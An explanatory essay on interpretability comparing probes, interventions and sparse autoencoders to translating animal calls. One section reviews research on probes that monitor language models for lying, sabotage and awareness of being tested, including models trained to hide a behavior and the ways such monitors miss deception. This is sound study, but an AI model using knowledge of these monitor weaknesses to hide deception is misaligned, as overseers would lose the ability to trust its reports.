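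Predicting whales' behavior from their codas has not shown what the codas mean either. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Talk to the Animals?* describes WhaleLM, a language model trained on codas, which predicted the whales' current behavior with 72 percent accuracy and future actions, such as diving, with 86 percent. A coda that often comes before a dive could be a proposal to dive or a by-product of getting ready for one. Whales also shorten and switch their codas when ship noise is present. In National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls*, David Gruber, who leads the whale research project CETI, wonders whether they are talking about the boats or just coping with the noise.

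Some of the newest work studies a model of the whales' calls instead of the whales themselves. *Listening to the Deep* (Maier, 2026) describes how Beguš, Leban and Gero trained a network to generate realistic codas and then examined which acoustic properties were important in it. They use the results as hypotheses about what whales might encode. A property can be important in the network but not to the whales, and the stand-ins used in interpretability have the same limitation.

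### Rival translations

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought the problem would remain even with more data. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but whenever a rabbit is there, so are attached parts of a rabbit, and pointing at one is also pointing at the other. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the local expression for "is the same as". If that expression could also mean "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker's answers would fit "rabbit part" just as well as "rabbit".

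Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree. He thought no further fact would then make one of them the correct one. He allowed that translations can differ less for sentences closely tied to what speakers can see and hear. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* replies that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high.

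Quine's argument casts more doubt on labels than on accounts of a network's steps. Suppose someone finds network B, which computes XOR by adding its inputs, without any notes on what the inputs stand for. If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", its second hidden unit is active when both inputs are true, and its output is true when exactly one of them is. If 1 means "false" and 0 means "true", the same unit is active when both inputs are false, and the output is true when the inputs match. No measurement or intervention inside the network can favor one reading, because every number is the same in both. The steps are also the same in both, so an account of them doesn't depend on which reading is right. Whether interventions can single out one account of the steps is a separate problem.

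### Codes that only the experimenter can read

Even a label that everyone accepts may describe something the system does not use. Neuroscientists often say that a neuron codes for a property of the world if its activity varies with that property. The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects, in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), that such codes often depend on details of the experiment that are not present in the neuron's activity.

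Suppose a neuron fires 2 times for a quiet sound on the left and 5 times for a quiet sound on the right, and a loud sound adds 3 to either number. An experimenter who plays only quiet sounds can always tell the direction from the number of spikes, but only because the loudness is fixed. Outside the laboratory, 5 spikes could come from a quiet sound on the right or a loud one on the left. Other neurons might signal the loudness, but then the brain would be using a different code from the one the experimenter found.

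In a passage quoted in *commentary on brette*, Brette concludes that the coding metaphor is "disconnected from the causal structure of the brain". This conclusion is sweeping, and the journal's page lists 27 related commentaries. But it is hard to dispute the narrower point that the brain doesn't necessarily decode a property just because an experimenter can decode it from a neuron. Similarly, network A's output doesn't depend on which input is larger.

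### Translating messages between machines

Some networks do send messages to each other. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) trained pairs of agents to play cooperative games while exchanging lists of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. The agents developed their own way of using the numbers, and no one could provide example translations because no one speaks both this "neuralese" and English.

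Andreas and colleagues matched messages by the beliefs they would give a listener. If a listener sees x_b and receives message z, the belief is the probability of each situation x_a that the speaker might be in:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

The mismatch between a message z and a proposed translation z′ is the average difference between the beliefs they produce:

q(z, z′) = E[D_KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))]

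Here E is the average over the situations in which the messages are likely to occur. D_KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is 0 when they are identical. The best translation has the lowest q.

They did not simply choose the translation that makes the listener act correctly, because that translation can be false. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener has to pull one lever if the target shape is large and another if it is small. Suppose that "few" fits one large shape, while "many" fits both a large hexagon and a small shape. If "hexagon" is translated as "many", the listener gives the hexagon a probability of ½ and has to guess which lever to pull, and D_KL is ln 2. If it is translated as "few", the listener always pulls the correct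 lever but is certain that the shape is not a hexagon, and D_KL is infinite.

Matching beliefs also limits how much the players can lose. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch is at most D, translation lowers a rational listener's average reward by at most √(2D). For a mismatch of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2, but for the hexagon the limit is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

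The method worked better than random translation but was far from perfect. In the driving game, a simulated listener used each translated message to choose between two possible situations. It chose correctly 57 percent of the time for translations in one direction and 61 percent in the other, where guessing would give 50 percent. With messages in their own language, the simulated human scored 77 percent and the machine 85 percent. When the researchers replayed human games and translated the human's messages for a machine partner, the average reward was 1.54, compared with 1.35 for random translations and 1.93 for two machines with a shared language.

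Brette's warning applies here too. The method is based on what an ideal listener could infer from a message, but Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that agents do not in general compute such beliefs explicitly. A message might reveal a car's exact position even if the receiving agent uses the message only to decide whether to brake. "I am at the north entrance" would then be a good translation of what the message reveals, but it would not explain well how the receiving network works.

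### Translating without knowing the situation

Andreas and colleagues knew the situations in which the agents sent their messages. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when recordings alone might be enough for translation. Their method considers many possible translators and chooses the one whose output is most plausible overall, according to something like a language model with broad knowledge of the world.

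They illustrate this with a few sentences about which animals eat which. "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so they probably correspond. "Siarc" appears twice in one Welsh sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that appears twice in a sentence. The other word that occurs with "siarc" is "eog", so "eog" probably means "salmon".

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model. With high probability, the share of sentences translated wrongly is at most of the order of

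log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

where n and r are the numbers of concepts in the target and source languages, d is the average number of connections per concept, m is the number of recorded sentences, and α measures from 0 to 1 how far the two languages agree about the world. More recordings shrink the second term but not the first, so even unlimited recordings could leave some errors. Halving the agreement makes the first term four times larger unless the language also has four times as many connections per concept. Complex languages are therefore easier to translate, because fewer wrong translations fit all their connections. The experiments used small artificial languages, and this is not yet evidence that the method works for whales.

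A wrong translator usually produces implausible text in the long run. If it turns "reef" into "ocean basin", it will eventually put sea turtles at the bottom of the deep ocean, and a good language model will assign that text a low probability. But Goldwasser and colleagues admit that a translation could be plausible throughout and still be wrong. Two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Fluent and consistent English is therefore weak evidence that a description of an activation is correct.

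### From calls to activations

The steps in the animal studies have close counterparts in interpretability.

| Animal study | Network study | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| A call occurs when a leopard is near. | An activation pattern occurs when the text is in French. | The two go together in the recorded cases. |
| A biologist glosses the call as "leopard". | A researcher labels the pattern "French". | The label fits those cases. |
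| A classifier predicts which elephant a call is for. | A probe predicts a property from an activation. | The information is present. |
| Elephants respond to a recorded call. | An intervention changes the output. | The state has an effect. |

Activation patching is the intervention closest to playback. A researcher records an activation on one input and inserts it while the network processes another. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler did something similar when they played a recorded leopard alarm call with no leopard nearby.

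None of these studies describes how the listener's brain gets from the sound to the response. A perfect playback experiment on vervets would show that the leopard alarm sends them up trees, but not the steps in between. If interpretability could do no more than this, researchers would often learn what information a network uses but seldom how the network computes with it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

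Interpretability can do more than animal playback studies because researchers have complete access to a network. They can change one direction while leaving the others alone, then follow the arithmetic from there to the output. Pardo and colleagues tested 17 elephants and could not separate the name from the rest of the rumble. This difference between animals and networks weakens the translation view more than any other, because it removes the main reason for stopping at a translation. It doesn't show that the labels already in use are faithful, and complete access doesn't guarantee an explanation short enough to understand. Interventions can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, a risk that playback of natural calls mostly avoids.

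Another difference is that language models learn from human text. A language model has to predict what people write about smartphones, for example, which whales do not discuss. It therefore probably tracks many distinctions for which people already have words, which gives it a lot of what Goldwasser and colleagues call common ground with us. Its inputs and outputs are also words with established uses, so their meanings are harder to swap than those in network B. This weakens the claim that human labels are foreign to the model, but not the claim that labels leave out the steps of its computation. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) makes a related point about dogs that press buttons to play recorded words such as "hungry". At best, Pilcher writes, the dog is "speaking" human language, and not the other way round. Language models produce human words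 because their training rewards it, but ordinary text prediction does not require the numbers computed between input and output to match human words, and some may stand for things people have never named.

Finally, an activation is not a message to anyone. Animals call to other animals, so a biologist can check a translation of a call against how the listeners respond. Later layers do take in the activation, and training adjusts them together with the earlier ones, so in a loose sense one layer signals to the next. But a layer applies fixed arithmetic and has no beliefs about the world for a translation to match. This makes Brette's worry more pressing, because the researcher may be the only one who reads the activations as a code. Still, an activation need not be a message for researchers to recover the computation. They need an account of what the later layers compute from it, and they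 can test that account by changing the activation and checking whether those layers respond as predicted.

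## Whether information that can be read out is used

To build a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through a network and saves each input's activation at a chosen layer. The researcher also labels each input for a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the network's own parameters unchanged. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on inputs not used in training.

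Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight, then adds up the results and an offset b:

s(h) = w · h + b

A linear probe predicts that a property is present if its score s is above zero. The probe's weights w form a direction in activation space, and s measures how far the activation lies along that direction. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network and can detect more complicated patterns.

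According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to find many properties in activations, including syntactic categories and sentence length. A probe that predicts a property accurately on new inputs shows that an observer can read the property from the activation, but not that the network uses it.

### A perfect probe for something the network ignores

Network A computes XOR by adding two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x − y) and h₂ = ReLU(y − x). A linear probe with weights 1 and −1 reads their difference instead.

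| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | Probe: h₁ − h₂ | Output: h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe reads 1 when only x is on, −1 when only y is on, and 0 when they match, so it is never wrong about which input was on. Now suppose an experimenter raises h₁ by some amount t and lowers h₂ by the same amount:

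probe: (h₁ + t) − (h₂ − t) = h₁ − h₂ + 2t

output: (h₁ + t) + (h₂ − t) = h₁ + h₂

The probe's reading changes by 2t, but the output stays the same. When x = 0, y = 1 and t = 1, the intervention swaps the two hidden values, so the probe's reading wrongly indicates that x was on. The information is present only because the network computes the two differences separately before adding them.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a definition of representation from Freiesleben that excludes such cases. A part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept occurs in the input and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. The difference h₁ − h₂ meets the first condition but not the second.

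### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. An activation usually contains enough information to identify the current word, so a large probe could memorize that "dog" is a noun even if the network had never sorted words into nouns and verbs. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this memorization by making a control version of the task of labeling words with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

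On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Judged by the real task alone, the two probes would have seemed equally informative. Cutting the nonlinear probe to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6, while its accuracy on the real task barely changed, at 97.2 percent.

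The control task also changed which layer of ELMo seemed to represent parts of speech better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best possible model for the control task therefore only memorizes labels, and the task may be nothing like language. Even a perfect baseline would not solve the problem of network A, where the probe has only two weights and memorizes nothing, but the network still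 does not use the information the probe reads out.

### Removing the information

If a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final word-prediction step. Because removing any directions may hurt performance, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

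| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

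BERT relies on part-of-speech information for this task. Removing that information lowers its accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowers it by fewer than 5. Probes can also easily detect where phrases start, but removing that information very slightly improves BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property lowered BERT's accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because erasing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random dimensions also eliminates most of its accuracy.

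Whether information counts as unused also depends on the task and on which layer a researcher tests. For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent. So phrase boundaries probably matter a little when BERT can't see the word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

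Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) encountered the same difficulty in much smaller networks. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, they trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could roughly read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the depth directions from the residual stream had almost no effect. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point. But further experiments inside the attention mechanism showed that the depth directions do help determine where attention goes, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first removal that depth was unused.

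Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used activation patching to study image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing some activations flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from activations at the positions showing the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer.

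### The Othello network

The best-known case in which probing and intervention agree involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. Its training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board.

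Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorization can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that start with it, and that copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong for more than 20 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 percent or so for a network with random parameters. Nonlinear probes were wrong for only 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 25 percent for the random network. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT represented the state of the board nonlinearly.

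"Emergent World Representations" describes a test of whether a network trained on Othello games uses the board state that a probe can read from its activations. The researchers adjusted the activations until a nonlinear probe's output showed one disc with its color changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions scored against the same altered boards. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59, and there the network could not have been recalling games that reached those boards.

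A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe was right for up to 99.6 percent of squares with these labels, compared with 75 percent with the labels "black" and "white".

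The labels make such a difference because converting one set to the other requires XOR. A disc is white if it is "yours" or it is white's turn, but not both. No single weighted sum can compute XOR, so a linear probe can't make the conversion. A nonlinear probe can make it in its hidden layer, as networks A and B do. So it seems likely that the original nonlinear probe was partly reading the network's version of the board and partly translating it into black and white.

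Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 for either without an edit.

Skeptics can fairly cite this history. Li and colleagues chose the labels any human player would choose and got accurate probes and successful interventions, but they were wrong about how the network represented the board. The interventions could not have revealed the mistake, because when it is black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same edit as changing it from "yours" to "mine". Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions".

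Supporters of recovery can reply that experiments found a better description. It needs a simpler probe and a simpler edit, and it also fits other parts of the network. For example, some attention heads (separate units within an attention block) switch at every turn so that they always attend to the current player's moves, or always to the opponent's. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including versions of Mistral and Qwen, and found that the models learned very similar board features. Li and colleagues were also right that the network tracks the board and uses it, so their description was more than a gloss.

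The improved account is still incomplete. If Othello-GPT always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often appear first. Editing the network's representation of the board still works late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. Nanda and colleagues think the network may have several circuits for finding legal moves, including simpler ones that work when few squares are empty.

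### Truth and deception in current models

The rules of Othello let a researcher compute the true board for every position. Researchers have no comparable way to establish what a language model believes or whether it is lying, which most recent probes try to detect. These probes are attractive as monitors because they take very little compute and might catch a lie that cannot be detected from the text. Some reports are encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes reading six layers of a model detect sabotage, as well as deception the model does not put into words.

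Researchers often score such probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds a monitor would need. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results reached 0.979, but it caught only 18.9 percent of cases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of neutral turns. Gemini produced the deceptive behavior in this experiment, while the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what Gemini had done. The experiment is therefore also a good example of translation, since the probe had no access to Gemini's own computation.

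How well lie detectors work also depends on where the lies come from. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie and found that detection improved as models became more capable. They then trained models to hide a behavior and kept those whose written reasoning showed that they knew what they were hiding. Two types of probe and a detector based on output probabilities did worse on these models. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The paper also reports a calibration error in an influential earlier probe. Correcting it lowered the share of lies the probe caught from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

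Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, which they consider well out of reach. An auditor with the weak hope can accept a translation into human terms, but the strong hope requires a probe that detects the model's belief itself.

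Many probes trained to detect truth turn out to detect something else. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told them to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, meaning they mostly scored the false answer as more truthful. The exception ranked false answers above true ones on other tests. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, which usually coincides with truth in their training data.

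von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer. Their new probe scored 1.0 on this test. That is unsurprising, since they designed the data for it, but the probe also reached 0.976 on a harder test with characters such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. As with Othello, testing exposed a wrong label and led to a better one. They expect to find more confusions of this kind, and on Gemma 4 one of the earlier probes passed all three of their special tests and still failed with the characters.

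Wording can confound probes in much the same way. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied the reply "I do not know the answer," which is a lie if the model can answer the question and honest if it cannot. Directions based on deceptive and honest role-play mostly tracked the wording of replies. When the wording was identical, the main role-play directions did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions could. Al Zami and colleagues built another direction from the same denial placed after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

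Results can also depend on how the experimenter words the prompts. To study whether models can tell that they are in a test, researchers often compute a direction by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that mention an evaluation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this with 36 combinations of wording on small open models. Across four Qwen models, measured awareness of tests rose with model size under some wordings (a correlation of 0.94) and fell under others (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in scores. The finding is a reason for caution about the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the direction came from a single pair of prompts, though Noël does not conclude that models can't recognize tests.

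Better tests of this kind clarify what a probe reads, but a researcher still has to intervene to find out what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder to split activations into parts. They ranked the parts twice, by how strongly the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 parts. Removing parts that were on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6 percent for parts that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 percent for random parts. The gap was smaller, 12 percent against 9, when they chose the parts using one half of the data and tested them on the other half.

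The parts that only the probe weighted heavily resemble the difference between the hidden units in network A. Removing them changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared parts did, but affected the answers less. When the model was instructed to deceive, removing 16 of the shared parts changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true". The model became more inclined to answer "false" whether or not that was correct, so the shared parts do not specifically control whether it answers honestly.

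*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar difference between what can be read from a model and what the model uses. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding domain-specific truth directions mostly made answers to factual questions more truthful, while adding a general truth direction made them less truthful. The paper suggests that a general direction may be enough for monitoring, but that reliably changing a model's behavior probably requires domain-specific ones. So "truth" may be a fair name for what an observer can read across many subjects, even if the model relies on several narrower distinctions when it answers.

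## Whether sparse autoencoders find the model's own units

Training a probe requires choosing a property in advance, and in the first Othello study the natural choice turned out to be wrong. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid that choice by learning from activations alone. An SAE splits each activation into a small number of directions that recur across many inputs. If the network's later layers use these directions, much of the recovery is done and people only have to name them. But the directions may be just a convenient way to divide up the activations, in which case the names are translations.

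An SAE's directions may also depend on the text that researchers run through the network to collect activations. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes that a model's true features should be a property of its weights, recognizable without the full dataset. It leaves open whether SAE features meet that standard.

### From activations to a dictionary

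An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers z, and the decoder uses z to rebuild the activation as ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Each entry of z is the amount of one direction that the decoder adds. A dictionary often has many more directions than an activation has numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of up to 98,304 directions for GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers. Only about 35 to 44 entries of z were above zero for a typical activation.

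Training adjusts both parts to lower this loss, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction measures the error. The sum, weighted by λ, penalizes the total size of the entries and pushes most of them to zero. Researchers fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could double the directions and halve the entries, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

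Neither part of the loss depends on whether people can understand an entry or whether the network uses its direction, so an unreadable, unused entry still lowers the loss if it helps rebuild activations with few active entries. Some variants do take the network's use of an activation into account. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. With standard SAEs, researchers hope that entries will be readable and used by the network, but they have to test for both after training.

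### Naming the entries

After training, a person or a language model names each entry in a separate step, by writing a description based on the texts that activate it most. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical automated version, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each entry from up to 15 such texts. A second copy then received the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the entry, and had to identify the ones that did. Its accuracy is the entry's readability score.

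Ronge and colleagues point out that descriptions made this way are based only on when an entry is active, not on its effect on the model's behavior. A high score therefore shows only that the description fits the entry's activity.

A description of this kind applies to a set of inputs, and the set may not match any human concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that is active for both tigers and cars. It also shows that some concepts cannot match any single entry. A ReLU entry is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a direction tracks temperature, with freezing at −1, mild at 0 and scorching at 1. An entry active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, so no single entry can represent "dangerous temperature". In general, one entry can separate a concept's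 examples from a finite set of other inputs only if no weighted average of the examples is also a weighted average of the other inputs.

### How sparsity can misstate the units

Even when a network's features are simple directions, the sparsity penalty can favor an SAE that learns the wrong directions. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "snake", and suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1. The network represents "snake" as a + b and, if we ignore everything about "sun" except its first letter, it represents "sun" as a.

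An SAE with entries along a and b describes this network correctly. On "snake" both entries equal 1, so the total activation is 2. Another SAE keeps the entry along a but replaces the one along b with an entry halfway between them, along (a + b)/√2. It can rebuild "snake" with that entry alone:

a + b = √2 × (a + b)/√2

The single entry has the value √2, or about 1.41.

| Word | Activation | Correct dictionary: entries for a and b | Total | Cheaper dictionary: entries for a and (a + b)/√2 | Total |
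|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | a | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| snake | a + b | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, so the loss is lower for the one with the smaller sparsity penalty, in which the entry for "starts with S" is off on "snake". The encoder can easily produce this pattern by taking the dot product of the activation with a − b, which gives (a − b) · a = 1 for "sun" and (a − b) · (a + b) = 0 for "snake". The network itself has not changed. A later layer that takes the dot product with a still gets a · (a + b) = 1 on "snake", so the network still represents the first letter, though a researcher who trusted the SAE would think it did not.

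Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption. They proved that when one feature occurs only together with another, even partial absorption lowers the penalty. If the entry for a falls to 1 − δ on "snake", the other entry can make up the difference with a value of √(1 + δ²). The total then falls steadily from 2 when δ = 0 to 1.41 when δ = 1. In a simulation with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one occurred only with another.

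Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, when they asked it for the first letters of words. One SAE entry seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed off on the word "short", while an entry for "short" came on. A probe had found a direction for "starts with S", and the "short" entry's component along it was about a fifth as large as the first entry's. But the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Setting it to zero hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other entry did. When they removed only its "starts with S" component, the entry no longer had a significant effect.

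They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. These results are strong evidence that an inactive entry does not mean the feature is absent, because the interventions show that the model was using the information. They are weaker evidence against the directions, since one of the sparser dictionary's directions in the example above is still exactly a. An SAE can therefore find a direction that the model uses and still misidentify when it is present. This would be a serious fault in a monitor for deception, because if one kind of deception had its own entry, the general "deception" entry might stay off in those cases.

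### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to split further. Sparsity is a reason to doubt that any size does. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square with two active entries, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active entry, "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that the network represents color and shape separately.

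The researchers compared two dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 entries, to see what small dictionaries miss. The larger one had 657 entries with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Adding entries like these to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

They then looked for combinations in a dictionary of 49,152 entries by training another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the entries' directions. The meta-SAE split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73 percent of the time when given only the descriptions of the entry's parts.

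These results count against the hope that a large enough dictionary will list a model's basic features. But they do not show that "Einstein" is only an artifact of the SAE. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variation among the directions, so the parts it found leave out much of what distinguishes one entry from another. The network might also use the same activation in more than one way. One circuit could use the combined direction to retrieve facts about Einstein, while another uses only the part for "German". Both directions would then be part of the network's own computation, though a dictionary built from either would describe one of the circuits clumsily. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, which fits the pluralist view, but they studied only two small language models.

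### Dictionaries from different random starts

If SAEs find a network's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the entries to make the average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

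Separate training runs shared 42 percent of 32,768 entries in Pythia 160M, a small open model, and only 30 percent of about 131,000 in the larger Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared entries were easy to describe, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same feature. One unshared entry, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a readability score of 0.865.

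Overlap rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for SAEs with an activation penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the penalty and smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90 percent of entries shared.

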